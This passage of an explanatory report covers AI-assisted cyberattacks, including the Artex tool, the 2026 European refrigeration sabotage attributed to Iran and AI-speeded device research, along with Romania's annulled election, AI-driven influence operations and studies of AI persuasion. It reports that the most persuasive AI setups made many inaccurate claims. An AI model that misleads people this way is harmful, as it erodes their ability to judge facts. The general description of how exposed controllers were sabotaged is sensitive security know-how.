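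Tests can also understate the danger. Harry Thomas of Frenos told Sabin that his team had used a fairly simple setup, and that a better one might have improved the scores. Real attackers can spend weeks on a target and help the model when it gets stuck. Industrial machines can react badly to unexpected commands, so a clumsy attack that would fail the test might still interrupt the water supply.

### The warnings of 2026

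In August 2026, American agencies issued an advisory about AI-written tools aimed at industrial controllers, the small computers that open valves and start pumps. Such tools could speed up the slow work of learning how a utility's controls operate, which Sandworm had to do before it could cut Ukraine's power.

In November, Britain's NCSC said it thinks AI is unlikely to change what attackers want but "highly likely" to help them attack faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). The agency also expects attackers to use AI-powered ransomware against British infrastructure by 2028 (Constantin, *NCSC annual review*, 2026).

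Richard Horne, the agency's chief executive, said the danger arose because AI could find and exploit flaws that organisations had tolerated for too long, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, adds that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise as fast as the number of flaws being found.

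On 5 December 2026, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned that hackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement. The FBI called Artex one example of a broader shift towards "largely automated cyberattacks".

The notice does not name any victims or say how many there were. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, notes that the notice does not identify the attackers either. Earlier that week, CISA had said it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving such tools in the United States. The Hacker News points out that CISA did not separate attempts from successful break-ins. The warnings are good evidence that attackers now use these tools widely, but they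 do not show how much damage the tools have done.

Artex is also very hard to withdraw. Its developer removed the original from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, after reports of abuse. The Hacker News cites a search that found 8,427 Artex control pages open to the internet between June and late November. Of these, 7,596 first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so the total is not a count of attackers.

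Criminals also use Artex. An FBI alert from November, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), describes thieves who used it against South Korean financial institutions and took personal data on about 67,000 people. The alert also says the tool lets people with little technical skill run complex attacks on many targets at once. When spies and thieves use the same free software, victims learn less about who attacked them from the tools left behind, and states can more easily deny involvement.

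### The case that defenders gain more

A software company that finds a flaw before attackers do can repair it for all its customers. This was the reasoning behind the restricted release of Mythos, and Mosk's study of the participating companies supports it. As further signs of progress, Horne reported in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand in a month.

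Defenders also have some lasting advantages. They can study their own source code, test their own machines openly and use AI to watch for intruders. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) quotes experts who think established security measures can largely control the danger from AI agents. Vapor Panda's reliance on familiar techniques supports their view. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike, who tried Artex, was impressed by its speed but told Sabin (2026), in *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare*, that such tools still need weaknesses to exploit.

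### The case that attackers gain more

A patch protects only those who install it. Utilities in particular cannot easily test or update their control systems without risking an interruption in service, and some of their equipment is so old that the manufacturer no longer issues patches. NCSC's *Cyber chief* attributes such weaknesses in British organisations to years of "tech on the cheap".

Publishing a repair can make things worse for these organisations, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, and AI makes this faster. CrowdStrike (2026) studied flaws with published, working attack code and found that 88 per cent of the exploitation it saw in the first half of 2026 took place within 48 hours of the code's release. This suggests that an organisation that installs repairs once a month will often be too late. The figure leaves out flaws that nobody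 exploited, so it does not show that attackers use most flaws within two days.

### Why repair time matters

An example with invented numbers shows how both sides can be right. Suppose many organisations use the same software. Each year attackers find some flaws unknown to its maker, and each of these secret flaws leaves every organisation exposed for 100 days. The maker also publishes repairs for other flaws. Attackers then need some time to work out how to exploit a published flaw. Once they do, any organisation that has not installed the repair is exposed until it does.

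- Without AI, attackers find 3 secret flaws a year. The maker publishes 10 repairs, and attackers need 30 days to exploit each flaw.
- If only attackers have AI, they find 20 secret flaws. The maker still publishes 10 repairs, but attackers now need only 2 days.
- If both sides have AI, the maker finds nearly all the flaws first. That leaves 1 secret flaw and 40 published repairs, and attackers still need 2 days.

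The table adds up the days of exposure across a year's worth of flaws, so two flaws open for ten days each count as 20 days.

| Time to install a repair | No AI | Only attackers have AI | Both have AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 300 | 2,000 | 100 |
| 14 days | 300 | 2,120 | 580 |
| 365 days | 3,650 | 5,630 | 14,620 |

With AI on both sides, an organisation that takes *R* days to install a repair has an exposure of 100 + 40(*R* − 2), for *R* of at least 2. When *R* is 7, this equals the 300 it faced without AI, so the organisation is safer with AI on both sides if it installs repairs in less than a week and more exposed if it takes longer.

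The organisation that takes two weeks to repair flaws is worse off than it was before AI, but much better off than if only attackers had AI, so it should want its suppliers to use AI too. The organisation that takes a year is worst off when both sides have AI, because its suppliers reveal flaws much faster than it can repair them.

The example probably exaggerates the harm to slow organisations. Attackers will not exploit every published flaw, and they might eventually have found many of those 40 themselves. A water company can protect a machine it cannot repair by disconnecting it from the internet, which may be quicker and cheaper than replacing it.

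Organisations have to contain intrusions quickly, as well as make repairs quickly. In some Artex attacks, the intruders gained powerful accounts in less than three hours, which could easily happen overnight while nobody is watching. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI therefore wants organisations to isolate affected systems and cancel stolen passwords automatically, and to let staff review the decision later. This is sensible in an office, where a false alarm might lock someone out for an hour. But at a water plant a false alarm could stop a pump, and an attacker might set one off on purpose, so plants would need to decide in advance which machines the software may disconnect.

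Repair time also limits what a restricted release like that of Mythos can achieve. Open-weight models have tended to catch up with the frontier within months, so companies with early access have about that long before many attackers have similar models. A software company can repair its main products in that time, but a utility that expects to keep the same controllers for 20 years gains little from it.

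## The attacks on European food refrigeration in 2026

In October and November 2026, hackers changed the settings of refrigeration systems across Europe so that freezers and chillers warmed the food inside them. The attacks spoiled stock in hundreds of shops and caused at least 15 fires. They took little skill, because many of the systems were open to the internet and still had their factory settings. France blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard for the October attack, while two pro-Russian groups claimed responsibility for the campaign. It is less clear who carried out the November attacks.

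### Two nights of attacks

Ice builds up inside a freezer, so its controller regularly warms the coils to melt it. On the night of 11–12 October, hackers got into the controllers at about 700 French supermarket sites and set the defrost cycle to high temperatures. CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), the French government's account, names Carrefour, Leclerc, Intermarché and three other large retailers among the victims. The attack also affected several small butchers, an abattoir and some food factories.

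A defrost cycle at an Intermarché near Bordeaux reportedly ran for eight hours and raised the temperature to about 50°C (DomainTools Investigations, *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage*, 2026). French investigators linked the attack to interference with equipment at several small hydroelectric plants, where the effects were moderate.

The second wave came three weeks later, on the night of 1–2 November, and reached from Portugal to Estonia. *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (Martin, 2026) reports that it affected businesses in at least 11 countries. Some of the cases below come from *Cyber-Attack on Refrigeration Systems Hits Supermarkets Across Europe* (Coker, 2026) and others from *Supermarket Attacks* (Cattler, 2026).

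| Country | What happened |
|---|---|
| Ireland | SuperValu took chilled and frozen food off the shelves in 13 of its 223 stores as a precaution. |
| Sweden | An ICA supermarket said that hackers had set its fridges and freezers to 50°C. |
| Belgium | Freezers warmed up at an Ikea in Mons. A butcher whose employee woke him at 3:30 a.m. found his cold store at 18°C. |
| Britain | The head of the NCSC knew of "a couple of instances" in which hackers had exploited vulnerable equipment. |

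There is no reliable total for the losses. The butcher estimated his losses at about $17,000. Sekoia's *The Cold Chain on Fire* cites directors of affected French stores who thought spoiled food and lost business could cost tens of millions of euros. This is plausible, since €20 million spread over 700 sites would be less than €30,000 each. For the later attacks, The Moscow Times' *Moscow Denies It's Behind Freezer Attacks at European Supermarkets* (2026) mentions millions of euros' worth of frozen goods. Even a high estimate for both waves would be a small fraction of the damage from NotPetya.

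### How the blood service avoided losses

The most dangerous attack in November was on the French national blood service. EFS (2026), the service's own statement, says that hackers reached cold rooms at three of its sites through a company that supplies refrigeration equipment. The rooms held plasma for transfusions and for making medicines.

The service's monitoring and alarm systems quickly alerted staff, who regained control of some cold rooms, shut down others and moved the plasma elsewhere. The service lost no blood products and kept collecting and distributing blood.

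Poireault (2026), in *France Blood Service Hack Sends Blood Storage Temperatures to 110°C*, reported that hackers turned the cold rooms up to 110°C. That was almost certainly the setting, not the rooms' actual temperature, because plasma could not have survived such heat. EFS gives no figure, saying only that someone raised the temperature and defrosting thresholds to very high levels. Martin (2026), in *French blood service hit by Europe-wide cyberattacks on refrigeration*, adds that a spokesperson could not answer questions about the make or model of the controls.

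This kind of alarm works whether a motor has failed or a hacker has changed a setting, as long as it does not depend on the hacked controller. Many shops could install one for far less than the butcher lost. A large cold store warms up slowly, so an alarm would give staff a chance to save what is inside, though it would not stop the attack itself.

### Sabotage that looked like maintenance

Retailers connect refrigeration controllers to the internet so that technicians can check temperatures, change defrosting schedules and diagnose faults at dozens of shops without visiting them. But many owners had left the controllers open to anyone, with the default passwords and settings unchanged.

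The hackers then gave the controllers ordinary commands. As with Volt Typhoon, security software had no malicious program to find, and a technician might have had a legitimate reason to change the same settings. Someone could have spotted the sabotage only by noticing that the change came from the wrong account or at a strange hour. The hackers had to stay hidden for only a few hours, rather than for years as Volt Typhoon did.

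DomainTools Investigations calls the method "trivial" and blames default installations and poor security management. Sekoia, which studied only controllers made by the Danish company Danfoss, emphasizes that owners had not installed patches for known flaws. The two explanations may apply to different shops, but both involve neglect that the owners or their contractors could have corrected.

Standard equipment made the attack easy to repeat. Sandworm spent 19 months preparing to cut the power in western Ukraine, partly because each electricity company had its own systems. Supermarket chains, by contrast, buy the same few models of controller for hundreds of shops, so hackers who learn to operate one model can send the same commands to every shop that uses it.

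Some owners reacted quickly. Coker's magazine reported on 15 October that the number of Danfoss controllers exposed to the internet in France had already fallen by 71 per cent. On 14 October, Romania's cybersecurity directorate issued an alert about the French attack, according to Curierul Național's *Incident de securitate ce vizează vulnerabilități ale unor instalații frigorifice* (2026), but Romania was still among the countries with victims in November. An alert helps only if it reaches someone who knows that the shop has such a controller and is allowed to change it.

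### The French case against Iran

On 9 November, four weeks after the first attack, France named Shahid Kaveh, a hacking unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The accusation came from a government centre that brings together France's cybersecurity agency, military cyber command and intelligence services. The unit has often claimed attacks under invented names, of which CyberAv3ngers is the best known. CERT-FR gives four reasons for blaming it:

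- The hackers used the same servers, in the same period, to examine equipment of a kind found in small power and water plants. Their techniques were ones the unit had used since at least April.
- They searched for targets with a scanning tool that the unit usually uses.
- A propaganda outlet connected to the unit publicized the attack on 13 October, the day after the French centre learned of it.
- Investigators found traces of Farsi, Iran's main language, on the hackers' servers.

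The shared servers are the best evidence, because another group would have had to copy the unit's techniques as well as attack the freezers. The other three points are weaker, because anyone can use the scanning tool or plant a few words of Farsi, and a propaganda outlet may promote somebody else's attack. The French centre calls its evidence a set of indications.

The combined strength of several clues depends on whether they are independent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that investigators initially put the chance that a particular group is guilty at one in four, or odds of 1 to 3. They find a clue that is five times as likely if the group did it as if someone else did. The odds become 5 to 3, a probability of about 63 per cent. A second, independent clue of the same strength raises them to 25 to 3, or about 89 per cent. But if a forger who planted the first clue would also have planted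 the second, the second adds little. The French clues are partly independent, since a forger could write in Farsi but would find it harder to control what an Iranian outlet published.

DomainTools Investigations reasonably objects that nobody outside the French government has verified the evidence, though intelligence services often cannot publish their best evidence without losing its source. France acted on its conclusion by summoning Iran's ambassador and saying it would seek European sanctions. Paris prosecutors opened a judicial investigation and requested international arrest warrants. Martin noted that Iran, which routinely denies hacking, had not responded by that evening.

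### The claims from Russia and the doubts from Romania

Five days before the French accusation, two pro-Russian groups, NoName057(16) and Z-Pentest, claimed responsibility in a video. They said they had exploited the way the systems were connected and had needed no malicious code, according to Sweden Herald's *Pro-Russian hacker groups claim responsibility for attacks on refrigeration systems across Europe* (2026). Elmelund (2026) reported in *Russiske grupper tager ansvar for angreb på kølediske* that the groups had boasted on closed Telegram channels of attacks in at least 20 countries on targets including waterworks, power stations and wineries.

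Both groups have attacked exposed industrial equipment before, so their claim was somewhat plausible, but everything in the video was already public. Both also depend on publicity and would have had little to lose by taking credit for someone else's attacks. In *Did Russian Hacktivists Claim Freezer Cyber Attacks?*, Shakirov (2026) at first thought that journalists had misunderstood the groups. He later accepted that they had claimed the attacks, but found that they had done so confusingly, without evidence and only after someone else had suggested it.

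The Kremlin dismissed European suspicions on 5 November as absurd and unsupported by evidence, according to Coșlea (2026), in *După ce s-a speculat că hackerii ruși au încălzit frigiderele și congelatoarele*. Moscow would probably have issued the same denial if it were guilty, but it had a point about the lack of public evidence. Cattler, who regards Russia as a reasonable suspect because of its record of sabotage in Europe, wrote the same day that nobody had publicly established a Russian role.

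Romania's national cybersecurity director thought the attacks were technically unsophisticated and did not suspect a state. He was right about the lack of sophistication, but that does little to rule out Iran. A state will use a simple method if it works, and Shahid Kaveh has specialized in poorly protected equipment since at least 2023. Because the attacks required little skill, investigators also cannot exclude criminals, activists or bored amateurs from the method alone.

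### Why November is harder to explain

The French report covers only the October attack. The two waves used the same method and had the same result, which suggests a single attacker. But by November, anyone who followed the news knew that such controllers were easy to reach, so a second group could have copied the first within three weeks.

There are some signs that the attacks were planned. Euronews' *Hackers probed Europe's fridge systems weeks before cyberattacks* (2026) describes earlier attempts to explore the systems. These attempts do not identify the attacker, because many people, including researchers, scan the internet for exposed equipment.

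Sabin (2026), in *Iran's hackers are building out an AI arsenal*, reports that researchers at the American security company Recorded Future now think the Iranian group Shahid Kaveh or an affiliate was probably behind both waves, though they have not independently connected the group's servers to either one. On the public evidence, Iran is the most likely culprit for the October wave. The case for November is weaker, but Iran is still the leading suspect.

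Shopkeepers can change a password without knowing who attacked them, and Cattler argues that governments should not wait to identify the attacker before improving their defences. Identifying the attacker matters more for sanctions and arrest warrants, and could also matter to insurers. Since 2023 Lloyd's of London has required cyber policies sold through its market to exclude some attacks by states, mainly those that form part of a war or seriously impair a country's ability to function. A French retailer's insurer might now try to use the government's accusation to refuse a claim, although damage to 700 sites would probably not count as serious impairment.

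### Iran's campaign against civilian equipment

The United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2026, and the United States was still at war with Iran in early December. Iran cannot match American air power, but its hackers can reach badly protected equipment in any country. The attacks on food refrigeration are part of a longer series of attacks, although the evidence of Iranian involvement varies.

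| When in 2026 | Target | Link to Iran |
|---|---|---|
| March and April | Industrial equipment of Israeli and American organisations, including Israeli refrigeration | Shahid Kaveh claimed responsibility. |
| Summer | American water systems | Officials suspect Iran. |
| Summer | Refrigeration at grocery shops on American military bases | Officials suspect Iran. |
| October | About 700 French supermarket sites | France formally blamed Shahid Kaveh. |
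| November | Refrigeration in at least 11 European countries | Recorded Future thinks Iranian involvement is likely. |
| Reported in late November | Up to 50 commercial ships | American officials are investigating. |

In early December, another report, by Unit 42, the research arm of the American security company Palo Alto Networks, described a sustained campaign by the same group against water, wastewater and energy organisations in the United States and Britain. The Hacker News' *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign* (2026) summarises the findings. In late 2023 the group mostly put political messages on the screens of one manufacturer's devices. Between February 2025 and August 2026 it developed tools for equipment from several manufacturers.

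France was not one of the countries that attacked Iran, so it is less obvious why Iran would choose French supermarkets. One possible explanation comes from commentators in Iranian-language media, who presented the October attack as proof that European infrastructure was vulnerable and warned of more attacks if European countries took part, even indirectly, in military action against Iran. These commentators may not have spoken for the government. Christophe Hansen, the European Union's food commissioner, thought the attackers wanted to disrupt supplies and weaken consumers' confidence in them.

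A government that uses sabotage to put pressure on another invites retaliation if it admits the attack, but if it says nothing, the victims may not know whom to appease. Publicity from an outlet close to the hackers lets a state hint at its role without accepting responsibility. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin that hackers aligned with Iran had recently become less vocal about their operations, so France may have fewer open claims to use as evidence in future.

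The same war included strikes on data centres, which were clearly major targets. A single freezer is far less important, but attacking freezers is useful to a weaker state because there are so many of them and their owners have rarely thought of themselves as military targets.

### What AI may have contributed

Nobody has shown that the refrigeration hackers used AI, but there are good reasons to think they could have. According to Sabin, OpenAI closed the accounts of some Iranian hackers in October 2024, after they asked ChatGPT about industrial equipment and used it to write attack scripts. By late 2026 Recorded Future had found signs that the group was using software that connects its users to many AI models through one interface. It also saw servers that probably belong to the group communicating with servers that host Anthropic's Claude.

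Some of the group's servers were ready for use in late November, but Recorded Future saw no new targets. It has not determined whether AI played a part in the European attacks. The closest thing to direct evidence comes from an Israeli specialist who had responded to such incidents. He told the American broadcaster NPR that AI appeared to be helping Iranian hackers quickly learn how to manipulate industrial refrigeration.

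Claroty, a company that protects industrial systems, tested how much time AI might save. Its researchers had spent six months studying Danfoss refrigeration equipment by hand. With AI, they reproduced the work in 28 minutes for about $6. If the original study took one person about 1,000 working hours, the AI was roughly 2,000 times as fast.

That comparison somewhat overstates the AI's advantage. Claroty already knew that the equipment was worth studying and what a correct answer looked like, while researchers who start from nothing spend much of their time on ideas that fail. The company also sells protection against such attacks. But even if the AI took a hundred times as long without Claroty's prior knowledge, it would finish in about two days.

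The hackers probably could have carried out the October attack without AI. CERT-FR says that Shahid Kaveh had scripts for finding and controlling several makes of industrial equipment by June 2024, when AI models were much weaker. Guessing factory-set passwords also does not take six months of research. AI may have shortened the preparation or helped the hackers choose refrigeration as a target.

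AI may have a larger effect on equipment that nobody has attacked yet. Buildings contain thousands of kinds of controller for heating, lifts, pumps and doors, and owners have had some protection because few hackers had a reason to learn how any one of them works. When learning about a new device costs a few dollars, a group can study many of them and pick out those that are common and badly defended. American agencies had already warned in August about AI-written tools for industrial equipment.

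Sean Tufts of Claroty nevertheless told Sabin that geopolitics was increasing attacks on industrial systems more than AI was. Shahid Kaveh's history supports his view. Shahid Kaveh was already attacking civilian equipment in 2023, before AI could have helped it much, and its attacks became far more aggressive once Iran was at war.

### Earlier warnings about refrigeration

People had known about this weakness for at least seven years. In February 2019 researchers at Safety Detective, a website that reviews security products, reported that thousands of refrigeration systems in supermarkets and hospitals were open to the internet. Many still had the factory password, and an intruder could have defrosted them. The Scottish company that made the systems replied that installers were supposed to change the password. In 2025 the security company Armis found ten flaws in Copeland controllers, which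 many supermarkets use, and Copeland released a fix.

Other warnings concerned food transport more than freezers. Tanium's *Spoilage Alert* responded to attacks on companies such as Peter Green Chilled, a British haulier. Ransomware had interrupted its deliveries to Tesco, Aldi and Sainsbury's. Tanium recognized that criminals could exploit the short life of fresh food, but its examples were firms that could not process orders or run deliveries, rather than firms whose freezers hackers had turned into heaters.

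The most specific warnings came in 2026. Before hackers attacked the French shops in October, Shahid Kaveh had claimed attacks on Israeli refrigeration and, in April, had scanned industrial equipment in France on a large scale. Intruders had also interfered with freezers on American bases. Two days after the October attack, LeMagIT's *Piratage de systèmes de gestion du froid* (2026) concluded that it had been foreseeable and avoidable. That seems right about the kind of attack, but a shop in Bordeaux could not have predicted from these warnings which night it would happen.

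### Why nobody treated freezers as critical infrastructure

A single supermarket is not critical to a country's food supply, because customers can go to another one, so officials have little reason to give it special protection. But when hundreds of shops depend on the same controller, an attacker can disable them together, and customers may find the next shop closed as well.

European law reflects this way of thinking. The EU's main cybersecurity directive, NIS2, covers companies that produce food on an industrial scale or sell it wholesale. It generally leaves out small firms and does not list shops that sell only to the public. The Belgian butcher would not be covered, though a large retailer with its own warehouses may be.

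No one clearly had the job of securing a freezer. Cattler describes how responsibility for this sort of equipment is split between operators, manufacturers, regulators and security agencies. A manufacturer may expect the installer to change the password, and the installer may assume that the shop will do it. The shopkeeper may not know that the freezer is online. Each can save a little time or money by leaving security to someone else, and before October 2026 doing so had rarely harmed them.

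Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, is due to require manufacturers from December 2027 to sell connected products with secure settings and to provide security updates. It will mostly apply to products sold after that date, and a commercial refrigeration system can run for 15 years or more. Many of the controllers exposed in autumn 2026 could therefore still be in use in the late 2030s, and protecting them would be left to their owners.

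## Romania's annulled presidential election

On 6 December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election two days before the runoff. Călin Georgescu, a little-known candidate with pro-Russian views, had won the first round with help from a coordinated campaign on TikTok. Romanian officials suspected Russia but have not published proof that it directed the campaign. Many critics think the annulment did more damage to Romanians' trust in their elections than the campaign did.

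### The first round and the annulment

A poll taken a few days before the vote on 24 November put Georgescu at 8 per cent. He won 2,120,401 votes, or 23 per cent, after declaring that he had spent nothing on his campaign. Elena Lasconi, a pro-European liberal, came second with 1,772,500. The Social Democratic prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu, missed the runoff by 2,740 votes.

The court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later President Klaus Iohannis declassified intelligence reports that described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active in the two weeks before the vote. Of these, 797 were created in 2016 and had done almost nothing until that November. According to the reports, an account belonging to a Romanian businessman, Bogdan Peșchir, had paid $381,000 in a month to TikTok users who promoted Georgescu. The reports also described more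 than 85,000 attempted cyberattacks on election computers, though nobody has shown that hackers changed the vote count.

The court then annulled the whole election, although Romanians abroad had already started voting in the runoff. It ruled that the campaign had manipulated voters and denied the other candidates an equal chance, through undeclared funding and the hidden use of digital technology and AI.

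### The rerun and the prosecutions

The electoral bureau barred Georgescu from the rerun in March 2025, and the court upheld its decision. George Simion, a nationalist who had opposed the annulment, won the new first round in May with 41 per cent. Nicușor Dan, the pro-European mayor of Bucharest, beat him in the runoff by 53.6 to 46.4 per cent.

Prosecutors charged Georgescu, the mercenary leader Horațiu Potra and 20 others with offences against the constitutional order. They say Potra's group planned to turn protests in Bucharest violent after the annulment. Georgescu denies wrongdoing. On 6 August 2026 the High Court rejected appeals from both sides and allowed the trial to begin (Dumitrescu, 2026, *Romania’s High Court clears trial of far-right ex-candidate Georgescu*). The case had reached only its second hearing by 28 September (Stoian, 2026, *Călin Georgescu îl atacă pe Siegfried Mureșan*).

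Because the alleged coup attempt came after the annulment, a guilty verdict would not show that Russia ran the TikTok campaign or that the campaign changed the result.

### Who paid, who directed it and whether it mattered

There is good evidence that people coordinated to promote Georgescu and that someone spent undeclared money on the campaign. The evidence that Russia directed it is weaker. The declassified reports compared the campaign with earlier Russian operations and described Russia's general hostility to Romania, but they did not trace the accounts to Moscow. In September 2025 the prosecutor general said investigators had found a Russian influence campaign that used companies with links to Russia, but no court has ruled on that claim.

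At least some of the money seems to have been Romanian. In December 2024 the news site Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced payments for one influencer campaign to the National Liberal Party, which belonged to the governing coalition and whose candidate finished fifth. The party denied that it had meant to help Georgescu. The interior ministry's declassified report had compared the campaign to a Russian operation in Ukraine but, as with the attacks on freezers, a familiar method was poor evidence of who was responsible.

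Nobody has shown how many votes the online campaign won for Georgescu. If the voters it won would otherwise have stayed at home, it needed to bring out about 351,000 of them, or one in six of his total, to get him into the runoff. That would be a large effect for a few weeks of videos, though his support did rise sharply in the final days. The polls may also have missed voters who already liked him, and many Romanians were angry with the governing parties for reasons unrelated to TikTok.

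The campaign could much more easily have changed who faced Georgescu in the runoff. If it took just 2,741 more votes from Prime Minister Ciolacu than from Lasconi, it kept Ciolacu out.

### Whether the annulment did the damage

Both runoff candidates condemned the court at the time. Lasconi warned of anarchy, and Georgescu spoke of an official coup (Cristescu, 2026, *Doi ani de la anularea alegerilor*). Neither was neutral, since each had lost a chance to become president. But Augustin Zegrean, a former president of the court, also says the annulment remains a black stain on its history (Novacovici and Hera, 2026, *Anularea alegerilor rămâne o pată neagră în istoria Curții Constituționale*).

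The critics have a strong case. The court reversed itself within four days, relying on intelligence summaries that the public could not check. To Georgescu's voters, it looked as though officials had cancelled a result they disliked. The annulment also suggested to foreign governments that a fairly cheap campaign, or even the suspicion of one, could stop an election in a NATO country. The Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, said in January 2025 that courts should annul elections only in very exceptional circumstances and should not rely on classified intelligence alone.

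Marian Enache, who led the court in 2024, defends the decision as "preventive constitutional justice" (Dobran, 2026, *Marian Enache, fostul preşedinte al CCR, explică anularea alegerilor din 2024*). The argument for acting early is reasonable, because removing a president after the inauguration would have been far harder than rerunning the vote. The complaint about hidden funding also holds whether the money came from Moscow or Bucharest. But breaches of funding rules usually lead to fines, and the court did not show that this one had decided the result.

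Turnout in the first round of the rerun was slightly higher than in the annulled vote, and it reached 65 per cent in the runoff, so Romanians had not given up on voting. Simion won 41 per cent in the first round, only four points more than he and Georgescu had won together in 2024. That does not look like a huge backlash against the annulment, though some people may have voted because they were angry, and tens of thousands joined protests. The court had a sound complaint about money, but it gave the public too little evidence for a step as drastic as annulling the election.

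### How losing trust differs from losing a service

An election depends on the losers believing that they lost. Officials have no instrument to measure how much of that belief remains, and they cannot restore it the way engineers restore power after hackers cut it off. Engineers can tell when the electricity is back, and it works whether or not customers trust the power company.

A warning about exposed freezer controls helps other shops protect themselves, whereas a warning about foreign interference may help voters recognize it but can also lead them to doubt a sound result. An attacker may therefore gain from being caught, especially if officials exaggerate the attack's effect. But if officials keep quiet, voters may not learn who is trying to influence them.

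Publishing the evidence early and being clear about its limits can reduce this problem. Romanian officials could have said that they had found coordinated accounts, suspected Russia and did not know how many votes had changed. Instead, most Romanians first saw the intelligence two days before the court acted on it.

### What AI adds to influence operations

The court mentioned AI, but the declassified reports mainly described coordinated accounts, paid influencers and TikTok's recommendation system. There is little public evidence that AI-made material helped Georgescu. AI would still make such a campaign cheaper, because one person can use it to write posts in many languages, make videos and run large numbers of false personas.

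Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used its Claude models. A French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, and more than 250 false accounts promoted them. Customers with different politics seem to have paid for the work. A Turkish company created about a thousand fake accounts on X and a system to profile voters in all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies.

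Most of the material attracted little or no genuine interest. Anthropic found that operations reached the most real people when state media distributed the content. One user, a former editor-in-chief of the Russian outlet Sputnik Moldova, spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president before the September 2025 parliamentary election, which her pro-European party still won.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports a similar result. People in Russia used ChatGPT to promote a supposed think tank that ranked countries by "sovereignty" and praised Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the think tank's site and found that 34 were copies of other people's work. Typical posts got few views, though some related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers.

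These operations had plenty of content but few readers. Georgescu's promoters found readers by paying people who already had an audience, and AI does little to lower that cost. The two companies may also be detecting only the less careful operators, since others can run open-weight models privately.

### The GoLaxy documents

The best-documented Chinese programme of this kind belongs to GoLaxy, a Beijing company founded by a state-run research institute in 2010. In August 2025 two researchers at Vanderbilt University in the United States revealed 399 pages of its internal documents, which Goldstein and Benson have since published in *The GoLaxy Documents*. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) reports that GoLaxy's listed clients include China's Taiwan Affairs Office and an army unit responsible for psychological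 operations against Taiwan. But Defense One (2025) notes that there is no public confirmation that the government directly controls the company.

GoLaxy's system collects political news, identifies influential people, writes material for particular audiences and spreads it through false accounts. The documents include 170 files on Taiwanese politicians and plans for at least 100 virtual personas that could converse in Mandarin, Taiwanese and English. The documents also contain dossiers on at least 117 Republican members of the US Congress, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. Taipei Times (2025), citing a Japanese newspaper, reports that planned targets included Taiwan's 2026 local elections and 2028 presidential election.

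Vanderbilt University (2025) said GoLaxy had apparently already used AI-driven propaganda in Hong Kong and Taiwan. The company denied the allegations, and parts of its website disappeared after the New York Times asked for comment.

No public evidence shows that GoLaxy changed opinion or votes anywhere. Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group, could confidently link only four social media accounts to the company. Some of the documents are sales material, which tends to overstate what a product can do, but even this material describes creating many convincing accounts without detection as difficult. Ohlberg (2026) found in *Outsourcing Influence* that the known accounts were at an early stage and that fully autonomous systems still seemed to be mostly in testing. She expects AI to help Chinese firms overcome a shortage of staff who write foreign languages well.

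### How persuasive AI is in conversation

A persona that can hold a conversation may be more effective than one that only posts slogans. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*. They had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with AI, across 19 language models and 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

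The average setup moved people 9.4 points towards the model's position, compared with a control group. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. About two-fifths of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

Models persuaded best when they gave many facts, or at least many checkable claims. Telling them to do so raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. This suggests that GoLaxy's dossiers may improve its arguments less than people fear, though they could still help it decide whom to approach.

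A model's later training affected its persuasiveness more than its size did. The researchers estimated that ten times as much computing power would add 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect, but two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The team also had a small open model write at least 12 possible replies at each turn and used a second model to pick the most persuasive one. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched one version of GPT-4o, so a government would not need a frontier model to run a persuasive chatbot.

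The most persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, against 78 per cent under other instructions. In the most persuasive setups, which moved people by an estimated 15.9 points, nearly 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate. But false claims did not seem to explain why the models were persuasive. Telling one model to invent facts made it less accurate but no more persuasive, so the errors may simply come from making so many claims.

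In a newer study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. They offered cash prizes for the best results.

| Who did the persuading | Average shift towards their position, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
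| Top performers in an online persuasion contest | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 12.9 |

AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It wrote almost 300 words per reply with hardly any delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Participants were also bad at noticing inaccurate claims. How often a persuader was wrong had almost no relation to whether participants thought it had made things up.

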